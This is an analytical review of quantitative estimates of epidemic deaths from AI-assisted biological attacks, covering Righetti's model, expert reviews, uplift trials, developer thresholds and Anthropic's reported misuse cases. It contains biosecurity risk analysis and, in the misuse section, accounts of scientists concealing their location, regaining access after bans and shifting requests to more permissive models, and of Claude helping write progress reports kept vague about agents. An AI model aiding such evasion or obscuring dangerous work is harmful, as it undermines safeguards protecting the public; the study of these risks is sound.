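The 90% ranges for R and D each span a factor of 100. The range for success in the laboratory spans a factor of ten for PhDs, but 40 for STEM graduates (0.1% to 4%) and for people with neither qualification. The remaining ranges span a factor of ten or less. PhDs dominate the baseline, and for them R and D together produce about three-quarters of the uncertainty, measured as variance on a logarithmic scale with the parameters treated as independent lognormals. Trials of AI assistance provide evidence about L, so they can reduce only part of the uncertainty in the result.

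The report has two values for R. The main table gives STEM graduates a rate of 0.03 per million a year, or one in 33 million. An appendix averages two estimates of the same rate and gets one in a billion, 30 times lower. Each value lies outside the 90% range that Righetti gives for the other. If the hand calculation uses the appendix's rate for STEM graduates and others, and still doubles it in the AI scenario, AI adds about 4,300 deaths a year instead of 30,000.

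For D, he uses data on natural epidemics, since no deliberate one has occurred. He draws on Marani and colleagues' historical data, Glennerster and colleagues' work based on that data, and estimates of twentieth-century influenza pandemics. He compares these with forecasters' answers. Some of the historical figures are deaths per year, so he assumes that an epidemic lasts two years. Apart from the influenza estimate, which is about 20 million deaths per pandemic, most of these sources imply a mean of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers that range to 0.4–1.1 million.

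In the hand calculation, the higher range gives 14,000 to 62,000 deaths a year in the AI scenario, and the lower range gives 5,500 to 15,000. One argument for the lower range is that forecasters, especially specialists, thought a human-caused epidemic with more than 100 million deaths was much less likely than the historical record implies. Another is Righetti's point that attackers might choose the virus that is easiest to make rather than the deadliest. An argument for the higher range is that people who set out to cause an epidemic are less likely than nature to produce a very mild one. Also, if the war average includes the world wars, it is hard to justify excluding the largest epidemics altogether from the comparison.

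He also uses the same death toll and range for all three groups. Several reviewers disagreed, and expected biology PhDs to be able to cause a hundred or a thousand times as much harm as STEM graduates. In his model, AI multiplies the total number of attacks by eight but only doubles attacks by PhDs, so if PhDs' attacks caused nearly all the deaths, AI would roughly double the risk.

### What eleven reviewers made of it

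In March and April 2025, Righetti asked six specialists and five superforecasters to check the model. He invited specialists who had published differing views, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters for the quality of their earlier answers. He advised each reviewer to spend about five hours and paid the specialists $1,000 and the superforecasters $400. The reviewers read a draft, gave a low and a high value for every parameter, saw the estimate those values implied, and then gave a final estimate, which could be different. Afterwards they saw one another's reasons and could revise their answers.

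| Source of median | Baseline deaths per year | With AI help in laboratory work and planning | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 2,000 | 14,000 | 12,000 |
| All eleven reviewers | 2,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| The six specialists | 5,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |

The reviewers' estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% in the AI scenario. Their 90% range for deaths in that scenario was 550 to 250,000, almost as wide as Righetti's. The specialists gave a higher baseline and thought AI would add less, but their median for a system that also helps find new viruses was 68,000 deaths a year, higher than Righetti's. The medians in each row come from separate questions, so subtracting them shows only roughly how much a typical reviewer thought AI would add.

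The medians agreed, but individual reviewers disagreed sharply. For some parameters, two reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap, so at least one of them was far too confident. The reviewers' typical range spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths.

Some of the reviewers' comments challenged the model's structure as well as its values. One reviewer could not separate success outside the laboratory from success inside it, and five in total doubted that success outside the laboratory was useful to estimate. Three thought it too speculative to assume that AI would make people more willing to attack. Another expected AI to have a stronger effect on biological threats than the other reviewers did, and another could not see how AI would solve a lone attacker's technical problems.

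Righetti gives different headline figures in a summary on GovAI's website, where the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. Those probabilities match the reviewers' medians in the full report and are lower than the author's own.

### Deaths the total leaves out

The total excludes attacks by states, terrorist organisations and other larger groups. Righetti expects AI to help these groups less than it helps lone wolves, and cites a 2024 assessment that put the chance of making a dangerous virus at 0–5% for novices and 40–50% for moderately equipped groups. But a smaller relative improvement can still add many deaths if a group is already more likely to succeed or can make a deadlier weapon.

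He leaves out non-contagious agents because attacks with them have killed few people. Terrorist attacks with biological agents killed nine people between 1970 and 2019. To add 1,000 expected deaths a year, such attacks would have to happen more than ten times a year and kill over 100 people each time, and he thinks governments would respond after the first few. He makes an exception for a large airborne attack of the kind the US Office of Technology Assessment studied in 1993, but he thinks a lone wolf could not carry one out.

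The total also excludes deaths from laboratory accidents and from the economic damage of an epidemic. Righetti estimates that damage separately, at about $570,000 per death.

### Why critics distrust such models for terrorism

Engineers developed this type of risk assessment for machines and industrial plants, where publishing a pump's failure rate does not change it. Attackers, however, can drop a plan that looks too hard or take up one that a new tool has made easier, so an estimate of their behaviour can go out of date as soon as defenders act on it. Righetti cites a paper on this subject by Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox, *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysis*.

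The models are also hard to test. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, observed that checking forecasts of rare events against the past yields little information. Analysts can also reach vastly different conclusions with similar methods, as Righetti says Matthew Bunn and John Mueller did on nuclear terrorism. The political scientist Gregory Koblentz notes that cognitive biases affect forecasts of terrorism with unconventional weapons.

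Long chains of probabilities have a weakness of their own, known as the multiple-stage fallacy. The chance of passing two stages is:

**P(L and O) = P(L) × P(O given L)**

People often multiply by the unconditional probability of O instead, which makes the result too low. A STEM graduate who manages to make a virus is probably more capable and determined than most, and so less likely to fail at the next stage. Righetti allows for this by raising O, but not consistently. He estimates O at about 20% for novices in general. He says in the text that he raises it to 50%, but the detailed table has 26% and the summary table 33%. In the hand calculation for the AI scenario, 26% gives 28,000 deaths a year, 33% gives 34,000 and 50% gives 49,000.

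He responds to the critics by following the remedies that their own field recommends. He keeps the model small enough to check, explains the arguments behind each number, collects a range of expert opinion and provides an interactive version that lets readers enter their own values. He argues that governments and AI companies have to decide on safeguards whether or not anyone produces an estimate, and that with explicit figures people can at least see where they disagree. This is a good reason to use the model to find disagreements, but a weaker reason to rely on its total, which a comparison with war requires, because explaining six uncertain numbers clearly does not make their product more accurate.

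### SaferAI's general method

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, proposes a similar approach for AI risks in general. Its models multiply four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that each step of the attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack causes.

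They build a model in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario into the four factors.
3. Estimate the baseline, with little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of what AI can do, such as scores on a test.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change at different values of those indicators.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

The fifth step goes further than Righetti's report, which estimates the effect of a few fixed test results. A formula that links any score to a level of risk would let analysts update an estimate whenever a new AI system appears, without consulting the experts again. An earlier paper by Murray tried this with a test of cybersecurity skills. The method also requires enough scenarios to represent most of the risk in an area. A biological model built this way would include some of the larger groups that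 Righetti leaves out.

Experts estimate the factors using the IDEA protocol, a version of the Delphi method. Because few people know both AI and the relevant field, Murray and colleagues also experiment with using language models as estimators, after comparing the models' answers with those of human experts. They believe that giving estimates as ranges and combining them by simulation lets them draw overall conclusions with high confidence. The simulation carries the experts' stated uncertainty through to the result, but it cannot correct a mistake that all the experts share.

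So far SaferAI has tested the method mainly on cyberattacks, with losses in dollars, although it intends the method for biological weapons too. Murray and colleagues argue that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage but yearly losses stay flat, the model has to be revised. This check is possible for cyberattacks because they cause losses every year. For biological weapons, they note, the lack of recent attacks only sets an upper limit on the risk.

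## Trials and tests of what AI adds to an attacker's skill

Righetti's model includes an assumed figure for how much AI raises the share of people who could make a virus. Researchers have tried to measure parts of that effect with written questions, planning exercises and laboratory trials. Written questions are easy to repeat for every new AI model, but answering them is very different from making a virus. A laboratory trial is much closer to what an attacker would have to do, but it takes months, and newer AI models are usually available by the time the results appear.

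| Kind of evidence | What it measures | Parameter in Righetti's model |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | Knowledge of laboratory problems | L (could make a known virus), indirectly |
| Planning exercises | Quality of a written plan | L and O (would not be stopped outside the laboratory), indirectly |
| Laboratory trials | Success at practical tasks | L |
| Studies of AI-designed viruses | Whether the designs work | E (chance of an epidemic) and D (deaths in one) |

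None of this evidence helps to estimate how many people would try.

### Questions about virology

The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions, 172 of which require images, on laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives test results for a new language model. The experts who provided the human scores had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues.

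*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) explains that each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer must identify every true one. On this test, o3 scored 43.8% and the virologists scored 22.1%. If each question had five statements, and a test-taker had the same independent chance of judging each one correctly, a score of 22% would require a 74% chance per statement and a score of 44% would require 85%. On those assumptions, o3 was clearly better than the virologists but did not know twice as much.

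A high score for an AI model also doesn't measure how much a novice could gain from using it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one longer computer task, either with or without AI.

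On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, compared with 22.2% for experts. Blind guessing would score about 6% on a question with four statements and less on longer ones, so the novices without AI may have done little better than guessing. Across all eight sets of tasks, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues report that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

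The AI models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices using AI scored 25.3%. People who learn to use the models better could therefore gain more than these novices did.

AI gave no advantage on a long virology problem for which all participants had received the key scientific paper. Those with only the internet scored 58.2% and those with AI scored 53.4%, a difference too small to be meaningful. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providing the paper removed the need to search for it, which is where AI might have helped most. If so, how much AI helps an attacker depends heavily on what the attacker could find without it. The result is uncertain because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

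Newer tests examine AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks themselves. *ABC-Bench* (2026) compares eight advanced models with human experts, who spent 175 hours on the same practical tasks in molecular biology. The agents matched or exceeded the experts. These tasks are closer to real work than a list of statements, although most are done on a computer.

### Planning exercises

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published the best-known early planning exercise in 2024. As Peppin and colleagues describe it, RAND recruited 45 people with varying experience of AI and biology and divided them into groups. Some groups had a language model and the internet, and others had only the internet. Each group wrote a plan for a biological attack, and judges scored the plans. Groups with AI did not score significantly higher than those without it. Groups using one of the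 two models scored slightly lower, and groups using the other scored slightly higher. Participants used the public versions of the models, which often refused to help, so the scores partly reflect the safeguards of the time.

OpenAI ran a larger study with GPT-4 in the same year. Its 100 participants, 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, used a research version of the model with weaker safeguards. On a ten-point scale, AI raised the accuracy of the PhDs' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

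For a time, few developers published such trials. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a human trial for only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic. Anthropic had given groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some groups used a version of its Claude model that had no safeguards, and others worked without it. No trial is listed for OpenAI despite the GPT-4 study, perhaps because the list covers only newer models.

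Results from 2026 show a clearer benefit from AI. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's safety tests of the model, describes a trial with 33 PhD-level biologists. Those with AI earned an average of 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. The judges considered none of the plans fully viable.

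The 2026 trial was small, and Anthropic was testing its own product, but the trial is still the best available sign that AI now helps experts plan, which the 2024 studies could not establish. Its scores cannot be compared directly with the 7 out of 9 that defines Righetti's scenario, because the judges scored different tasks on different scales. His scenario also concerns graduates rather than experts.

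### The laboratory trial of 2025

Earlier laboratory studies of AI assistance were short or had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study, the randomised trial that the Forecasting Research Institute's second panel tried to predict. Righetti is one of the paper's two senior authors. The trial's funders include the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

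The team recruited 153 people in the Boston area, none with more than two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were in biological fields. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had the same four hours of training in how to use language models.

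Participants then worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no instructions, and chose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence that stood in for making a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order, so the trial provides no evidence that AI made people worse at the task. It is more useful to ask how large a benefit the trial could have missed.

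The success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower in the group with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10 points lower to 7 points higher. People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed as people without it, with an interval of 0.24 to 2.62. For these people, models and tasks, the trial is evidence against AI raising the success rate by much more than 7 points, or multiplying it by much more than two and a half, but it does not rule out a doubling.

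Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial expecting 18.8% of people to finish without AI and 40.4% with it, but far fewer did. They calculate that, at the success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as this one had.

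After the trial, the team combined the results from all five tasks in one analysis. It suggests that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For the core tasks, the ratio is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Both intervals include no effect and a doubling. These estimates deserve less weight than results from the planned analysis would, because the team chose this method after low completion rates had weakened the original one.

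AI did seem to help people get further. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in six months, but the trial was too short to test this. In Righetti's model, most successful attackers persist for at least six months.

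### What the trial implies for the ten-point assumption

Righetti's scenario requires a rise of 10 percentage points, which is outside the trial's interval, so the models of mid-2025 probably did not meet his condition. The comparison is imperfect, because the participants had less time than his scenario allows and most had not yet graduated, but they also had a ready-made laboratory and did simplified tasks separately rather than as one project.

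A benefit too small for the trial to detect could still matter. In the hand calculation from Righetti's table, people without biology PhDs account for about 1,300 of the 4,300 expected deaths a year at the baseline. Raising only their success in the laboratory has these effects:

| Change in laboratory success | Consistent with the trial? | Added deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.32 times as likely (pooled estimate) | Yes | 400 |
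| 2.62 times as likely (upper limit of the main result) | Just | 2,100 |
| From 1% to 11%, STEM graduates only (Righetti's scenario) | No | 9,900 |

If the trial is a fair guide, mid-2025 models added at most about a fifth as many deaths through graduates' laboratory skills as the ten-point assumption would add. The first two rows assume that a ratio measured on fairly easy tasks also holds for making a dangerous virus, which is much harder. Righetti puts graduates' success at that task at only 1%. A trial would need more than a thousand people in each group to detect a rise from 1% to 2.6%.

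The table also leaves out biology PhDs, who matter most at the baseline. No published laboratory trial appears to have tested how much AI helps experienced biologists, so there is no trial evidence for or against Righetti's assumption that it doubles their success in the laboratory. The planning studies suggest that they may gain more than novices do, partly because they can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers.

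### Peppin's criticism and the replies

Peppin and colleagues base their sceptical case on the studies available in late 2024. Three of these compared AI with the internet, and none showed a clear increase in risk. All three involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific. Peppin and colleagues conclude that access to information through the language models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack. They also argue that information is only an early step, since an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

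The first conclusion was stronger than the evidence allowed. A study that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. This was a limitation even of the laboratory trial, which had 153 participants. RAND's 45 participants worked in groups, so the judges had fewer than 45 plans to compare. Peppin and colleagues accept that the samples were small and that future models might be more dangerous, but they treat the lack of significant results as evidence of little effect.

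Later work by Zhang and colleagues found that AI gave people a large benefit over the internet on computer tasks, which undermines the critics' claim that AI adds little to what people could already look up. Hong and colleagues ran the kind of controlled, realistic test the critics had asked for, and its main result supports the critics' view that practical skill is a separate barrier. *ABC-Bench* and the virology test did not measure novices' practical skill, so high scores on them do not refute that view.

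One reply is that the laboratory trial understates the danger. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a later analysis arguing that researchers exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people usually learn by watching and doing. According to that analysis, current models can give accurate guidance for making a known virus. In the trial, the models often gave wrong answers on the most technical task, which newer models may well get right. But participants also had to know what to ask and do the work by hand, so accurate instructions would solve only part of the problem.

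The trial's records show several reasons why test scores overstate how much AI helps a novice. Experts write test questions in precise technical language and supply the relevant facts, whereas a novice has to notice that something is wrong and describe it. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to the models. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. People who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, and the AI group's confidence that AI was useful fell between the second week and the eighth.

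There are equally good reasons to think that results from old models understate what AI could do today. The trial began with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, which developers have replaced several times since. Hong and colleagues say their results should not be used to estimate the worst case, or what AI could do with better interfaces and automated laboratory equipment. Users are also becoming more experienced. An attacker, unlike the participants, would not have to stop after four hours a day or avoid reading at home.

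These errors do not predictably cancel out. The rise in test scores since 2025 shows that models can give more correct information, but no one has measured how much of it a novice can put into practice. Until someone repeats the trial with current models and more people, the mid-2025 result is a reasonable estimate for the models tested but only weak evidence about later ones.

### What AI developers report

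Developers now judge for themselves whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons. In its September 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic (2026) treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in that model's July card.

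By October 2026, Anthropic was also treating Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model built for speed, as having reached CB-1, the lower threshold. It based that decision on automated tests, without experts or human participants. In late 2024, OpenAI said that its o1-preview and o1-mini models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because they could not replace hands-on laboratory skills. The two companies define their thresholds differently, so comparing these judgments gives only a rough measure of how far the technology has advanced.

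The judgement about new weapons has become harder. Anthropic described its June 2026 decision on Claude Mythos 5 as much less clear than earlier ones, and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards. Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 5.5 are broader than those for Opus 5 and also restrict some biology research that could be used for harm. Anthropic says the related model Sonnet 5.5 struggled with long, open-ended research tasks, which limits how far the model could replace a human expert.

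The threshold has also changed. The independent tracker ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic used to define CB-2 in terms of helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new wording requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but replacing such specialists appears to be a higher bar than helping a team that already has experts, so a more capable model than before may now be rated "not CB-2".

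Statements by other developers and by governments are hard to combine with these results. The *Beam* report says its model is among the highest scorers on the text-only part of the virology test, where experts scored 21.1%, but cautions that the test measures knowledge and not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in 2025 that AI had surpassed PhD-level experts at solving laboratory problems. Neither statement includes an estimate of how much AI increases a novice's chance of success.

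In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to convert the companies' thresholds into a common unit, expected harm per year. They produced an illustrative conversion for cyberattacks but found too little evidence to support any number for biology. They also point out that companies often rely on private tests, so outsiders cannot check whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's CB-1 finding is therefore best read as a cautious company's reason to add safeguards. The finding is consistent with both Righetti's ten-point rise and a much smaller one.

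### Viruses designed with AI

Most of these tests concern known viruses. The most relevant experiments on designing new ones involve bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, not people. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, researchers used Evo and Evo 2, AI models trained on DNA, to write complete bacteriophage genomes. In laboratory tests, 16 of the resulting viruses worked, and their genomes differed substantially from known ones.

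This was an advance because earlier AI systems had designed single proteins or genes but not a whole virus. But the researchers started from a small, well-studied virus, and a later study found that Evo 2's working designs stay close to known sequences. Evo 2's developers also excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data, although other researchers have shown that excluding data alone is not a sufficient safeguard.

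No published study has reported a new AI-designed human pathogen that worked in the laboratory. To cause a pandemic, a virus would have to multiply in human cells, spread from person to person and cause severe disease. Designing working bacteriophages does not show that AI can produce any of these properties. The lack of a published example is only weak evidence that AI cannot design such a pathogen, because responsible laboratories have good reason not to try and any state that succeeded would probably keep it secret.

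Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues that governments should build several layers of defence before the technology becomes undeniably advanced. This is a sensible case for preparation even without knowing how soon AI could design a human virus, but an estimate of deaths requires that knowledge. Righetti's assumptions about AI that helps find new viruses multiply expected deaths by six in the hand calculation, and no experiment supports those assumptions.

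## How many people would try, and with which AI systems

The main evidence on how many people would try to start an epidemic is the record of past attacks, which is short.

### The record of biological attacks

| Attacker | Period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, in China | Second World War | One attack started an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people |
| Rhodesia | 1970s | Hundreds of African nationalists died from chemical and biological weapons combined |
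| Aum Shinrikyo, in Japan | 1990s | Its attempts at biological attacks failed |
| Sender of the anthrax letters, in the United States | 2001 | Five people died |

States caused nearly all of these deaths. Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people, but with a chemical weapon. The anthrax letters remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, according to Transformer.

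Deaths from older biological attacks are hard to distinguish from deaths from natural disease. In 1763, the British commander Jeffery Amherst plotted to infect Native Americans with smallpox. About a hundred Native Americans died of smallpox in the Ohio Country that year, and nobody knows how many of those deaths, if any, his plan caused.

Attempts are more common than attacks. Righetti uses a database of terrorist plots that lists 130 attempts to obtain a biological weapon, 26 of which succeeded. The true success rate is probably lower, because attempts that people abandon early are rarely discovered.

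### Low intent or lack of skill

Biological attacks may have been rare and killed few people because hardly anyone wants to carry one out, or because more people want to but lack the skill. The record fits both explanations, and the effect of AI depends on which is right.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one attack succeeds every 50 years. There might be only one would-be attacker in that time, who has the skill to succeed, or there might be 100, of whom 1% have the skill. If AI made would-be attackers ten times as likely to have the skill, the number of successful attacks every 50 years would stay at one in the first case, because the only would-be attacker was already capable, but would rise to ten in the second.

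Few people seem to want to carry out a biological attack. There are more trained biologists than 25 years ago, but no biological attack since has killed more Americans than the anthrax letters. Most terrorists want attention for a cause, and bombs are an easier way to get it. A contagious disease could also kill an attacker's own supporters. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person, and that COVID-19 does not seem to have made either group more interested in biological weapons.

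Other facts suggest that difficulty deters people from attempting biological attacks. Aum Shinrikyo tried biological weapons and failed, and Bruce Ivins, the suspected sender of the anthrax letters, was an anthrax researcher. Lone attackers have fewer allies to protect than an organisation does, and a few ideologies, such as those of doomsday cults, could justify indiscriminate killing. The record also leaves out anyone who would attack only if they had a good chance of killing almost everyone, because nobody has had that chance.

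The argument that few people would try is strongest for trained biologists, who have had the skill for decades and almost never used it to kill. It is weaker for the far larger number of people without that training, because most of them have never had a realistic opportunity. AI could change this group's abilities the most. Almost all the experts Righetti interviewed thought the motive was exceptionally rare, though several considered an attempt plausible about once in a generation.

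### Estimating intent from similar events

Righetti estimates how many people would attempt an attack by using reference classes, which are groups of comparable events whose frequency can stand in for that of an event nobody has observed. He expresses each frequency as attempts per million people per year.

| Source of the estimate | Attempts per million people per year | How Righetti uses it |
|---|---|---|
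| Known attempts to obtain biological weapons | About 0.01 (STEM graduates) | Rough estimate |
| Plots to assassinate US presidents | About 0.1 | Rough estimate |
| Number of people with relevant extreme beliefs, multiplied by the share of extremists who turn violent | 0.00002 to 0.01 | Lower limit |
| Survey of specialists and superforecasters | 0.01 to 100 (STEM graduates), 1 to 100 (biology PhDs) | Upper limit |

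The first estimate starts from 13 cases of people who pursued biological agents between 1993 and 2024, which is evidently a narrower selection than the 130 attempts above. About half of these people seem to have had a STEM degree. A separate review found roughly two cases in which a STEM graduate might have chosen an agent capable of causing an epidemic. Two cases in about 200 million person-years is a rate of about 0.01 per million person-years.

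The estimate from assassination plots is less reliable. Righetti assumes that attempts to cause an epidemic anywhere in the world are about as frequent as publicly known plots by Americans against their president. He divides the 32 such plots since the Second World War by 400 million person-years. But Americans have lived almost 20 billion person-years since 1945, and dividing by that figure gives about 0.002 plots per million person-years. That is close to the rate of one in a billion in his appendix and far below the rates in his main table.

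Some of the survey answers are too high to believe. A rate of 100 per million would mean 2,000 attempts a year among the world's roughly 20 million STEM graduates with enough money to try. Righetti suspects some respondents misread the question.

He chose rates of 0.3 per million for biology PhDs, 0.03 for STEM graduates and 0.01 for others. If these rates apply to everyone in each group, PhDs would make about 0.05 attempts a year, STEM graduates 0.6 and other people 2. That is two or three attempts a year worldwide, most of them by people with almost no chance of success. In his AI scenario, the total rises to about five.

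Public records probably miss many attempts. American police forces do not have to report every plot they stop, and some people give up before anyone notices. Righetti gives the example of ricin, a poison that does not spread between people. The United States has had about eight public incidents involving ricin this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists told him that more than 10 people a year intend to use it, over 30 times as many.

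If records missed epidemic plots to the same degree, the rate for STEM graduates would rise from 0.01 to 0.3 per million, which is the upper limit of Righetti's 90% range and ten times the rate he chose. But the comparison is weak because someone who wants to poison one person may have little in common with someone who wants to start an epidemic. Governments with access to secret intelligence could probably narrow the range more than academic researchers can.

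Intent also changes over time. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 a year in the 2010s, and people with no direct connection to a group carried out half of them. Some studies suggest that media coverage of suicides and mass shootings leads to imitation. An estimate based on the long-run average number of attempts could therefore be badly wrong within a few years of one well-publicised attack.

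### How intent depends on capability

Righetti's model uses separate numbers for willingness and ability, but he points out that they are probably linked. Someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects three months of work and a 20% chance. The average work per success would be 100 years in the first case and 15 months in the second.

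Suppose that ten people a year try to start an epidemic, that each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, and that an epidemic kills a million people on average. These are invented figures:

| Situation | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| AI doubles the chance of success | 10 | 0.2% | 20,000 |
| Twice as many people try | 20 | 0.1% | 20,000 |
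| Both happen | 20 | 0.2% | 40,000 |

Doubling both quadruples the risk, from 10,000 deaths to 40,000. An analyst who studied the two effects separately would find 10,000 added deaths from each and miss another 10,000 that occur only when they are combined.

The link can be written as a formula. If attempts rise as a power k of the chance of success, then:

**Increase in risk = (increase in chance of success)^(1 + k)**

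Doubling the chance of success doubles the risk if k is 0, because people's chances don't affect whether they try. If k is 1, the risk quadruples because attempts double too, as in the last row of the table. In Righetti's AI scenario, STEM graduates are 11 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory and twice as likely to try, which corresponds to a k of about 0.29. Attacks by STEM graduates therefore rise 22-fold, compared with 121-fold if k were 1.

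Nobody has measured k. People's decisions to attempt an attack depend more on what they believe their chances are than on their true chances. If would-be attackers overestimate AI, there could be more attempts without a higher success rate, and some people would give up once they learned how hard the work was. But historical rates of attempts come from a period when success looked very unlikely, so using them unchanged for a world with much more capable AI assumes that k is 0.

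### Misuse that Anthropic has observed

AI companies can see some of what their users attempt. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used the company's Claude models for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

| Research | What Claude contributed |
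|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity, with work planned at a military institute | Nothing at first, because a filter blocked the requests; later, help with editing research documents |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Help with study planning, data analysis and writing, from Anthropic's weakest models only |
| How one family of viruses evades the immune system | A complete grant application in about an hour |
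| A collection of animal venoms for designing medicines, which could also yield paralysing agents | Help with building the collection and a design program |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Help with the designs and with progress reports that were vague about the agents, at the user's request |

The users were working scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, and they had concealed their location. Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm, and it does not name the countries or institutions. Each project could have a medical purpose. The immune evasion study, for example, was designed to show that removing a gene weakened a virus.

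Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* describes the cases as examples of models "being used to develop biological weapons", although Anthropic says only that the work could support such development. The article also quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, who stresses that users do not announce a plan to kill everybody. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before their release, called them "chilling".

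The cases show that scientists with links to states want these models enough to evade controls. None of the users was a novice or appeared to be planning an attack, so the cases do not help to estimate the number of lone attackers. Righetti's total excludes states, so it does not cover the part of the risk that these cases concern.

The cases also don't show that AI has made an attack more likely. None involved a completed weapon, a release or a death. Anthropic judged that Claude's help with the bird flu research was limited and mostly clerical. Drafting a grant application in an hour saves time, but the scientists might have written a similar one without AI. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat to which Claude contributes.

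Anthropic's five cases can't be used to estimate a rate, because it chose them for being notable and because the number it finds depends on how closely it looks. In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had harmful uses.

Bans had a limited effect in the first case. The operator of the platform that the researchers used regained access within days, and later sent biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. A safeguard on one company's model may therefore shift some misuse to other models instead of preventing it.

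### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it privately, so its developer cannot ban people from using it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that developers cannot recall such a model after its release and that users can bypass its built-in safeguards. They found that open-weight models were rapidly catching up with closed models in performance.

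Safeguards on closed models can delay access to a dangerous capability only until open-weight models catch up. If open-weight models are a year behind, the delay is about a year. The gap may differ in biology from the gap in general performance, because a developer can remove virology from a model's training data. For biological design tools there is often no delay, because most are already open-source. Transformer cites research by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and whether it was openly available.

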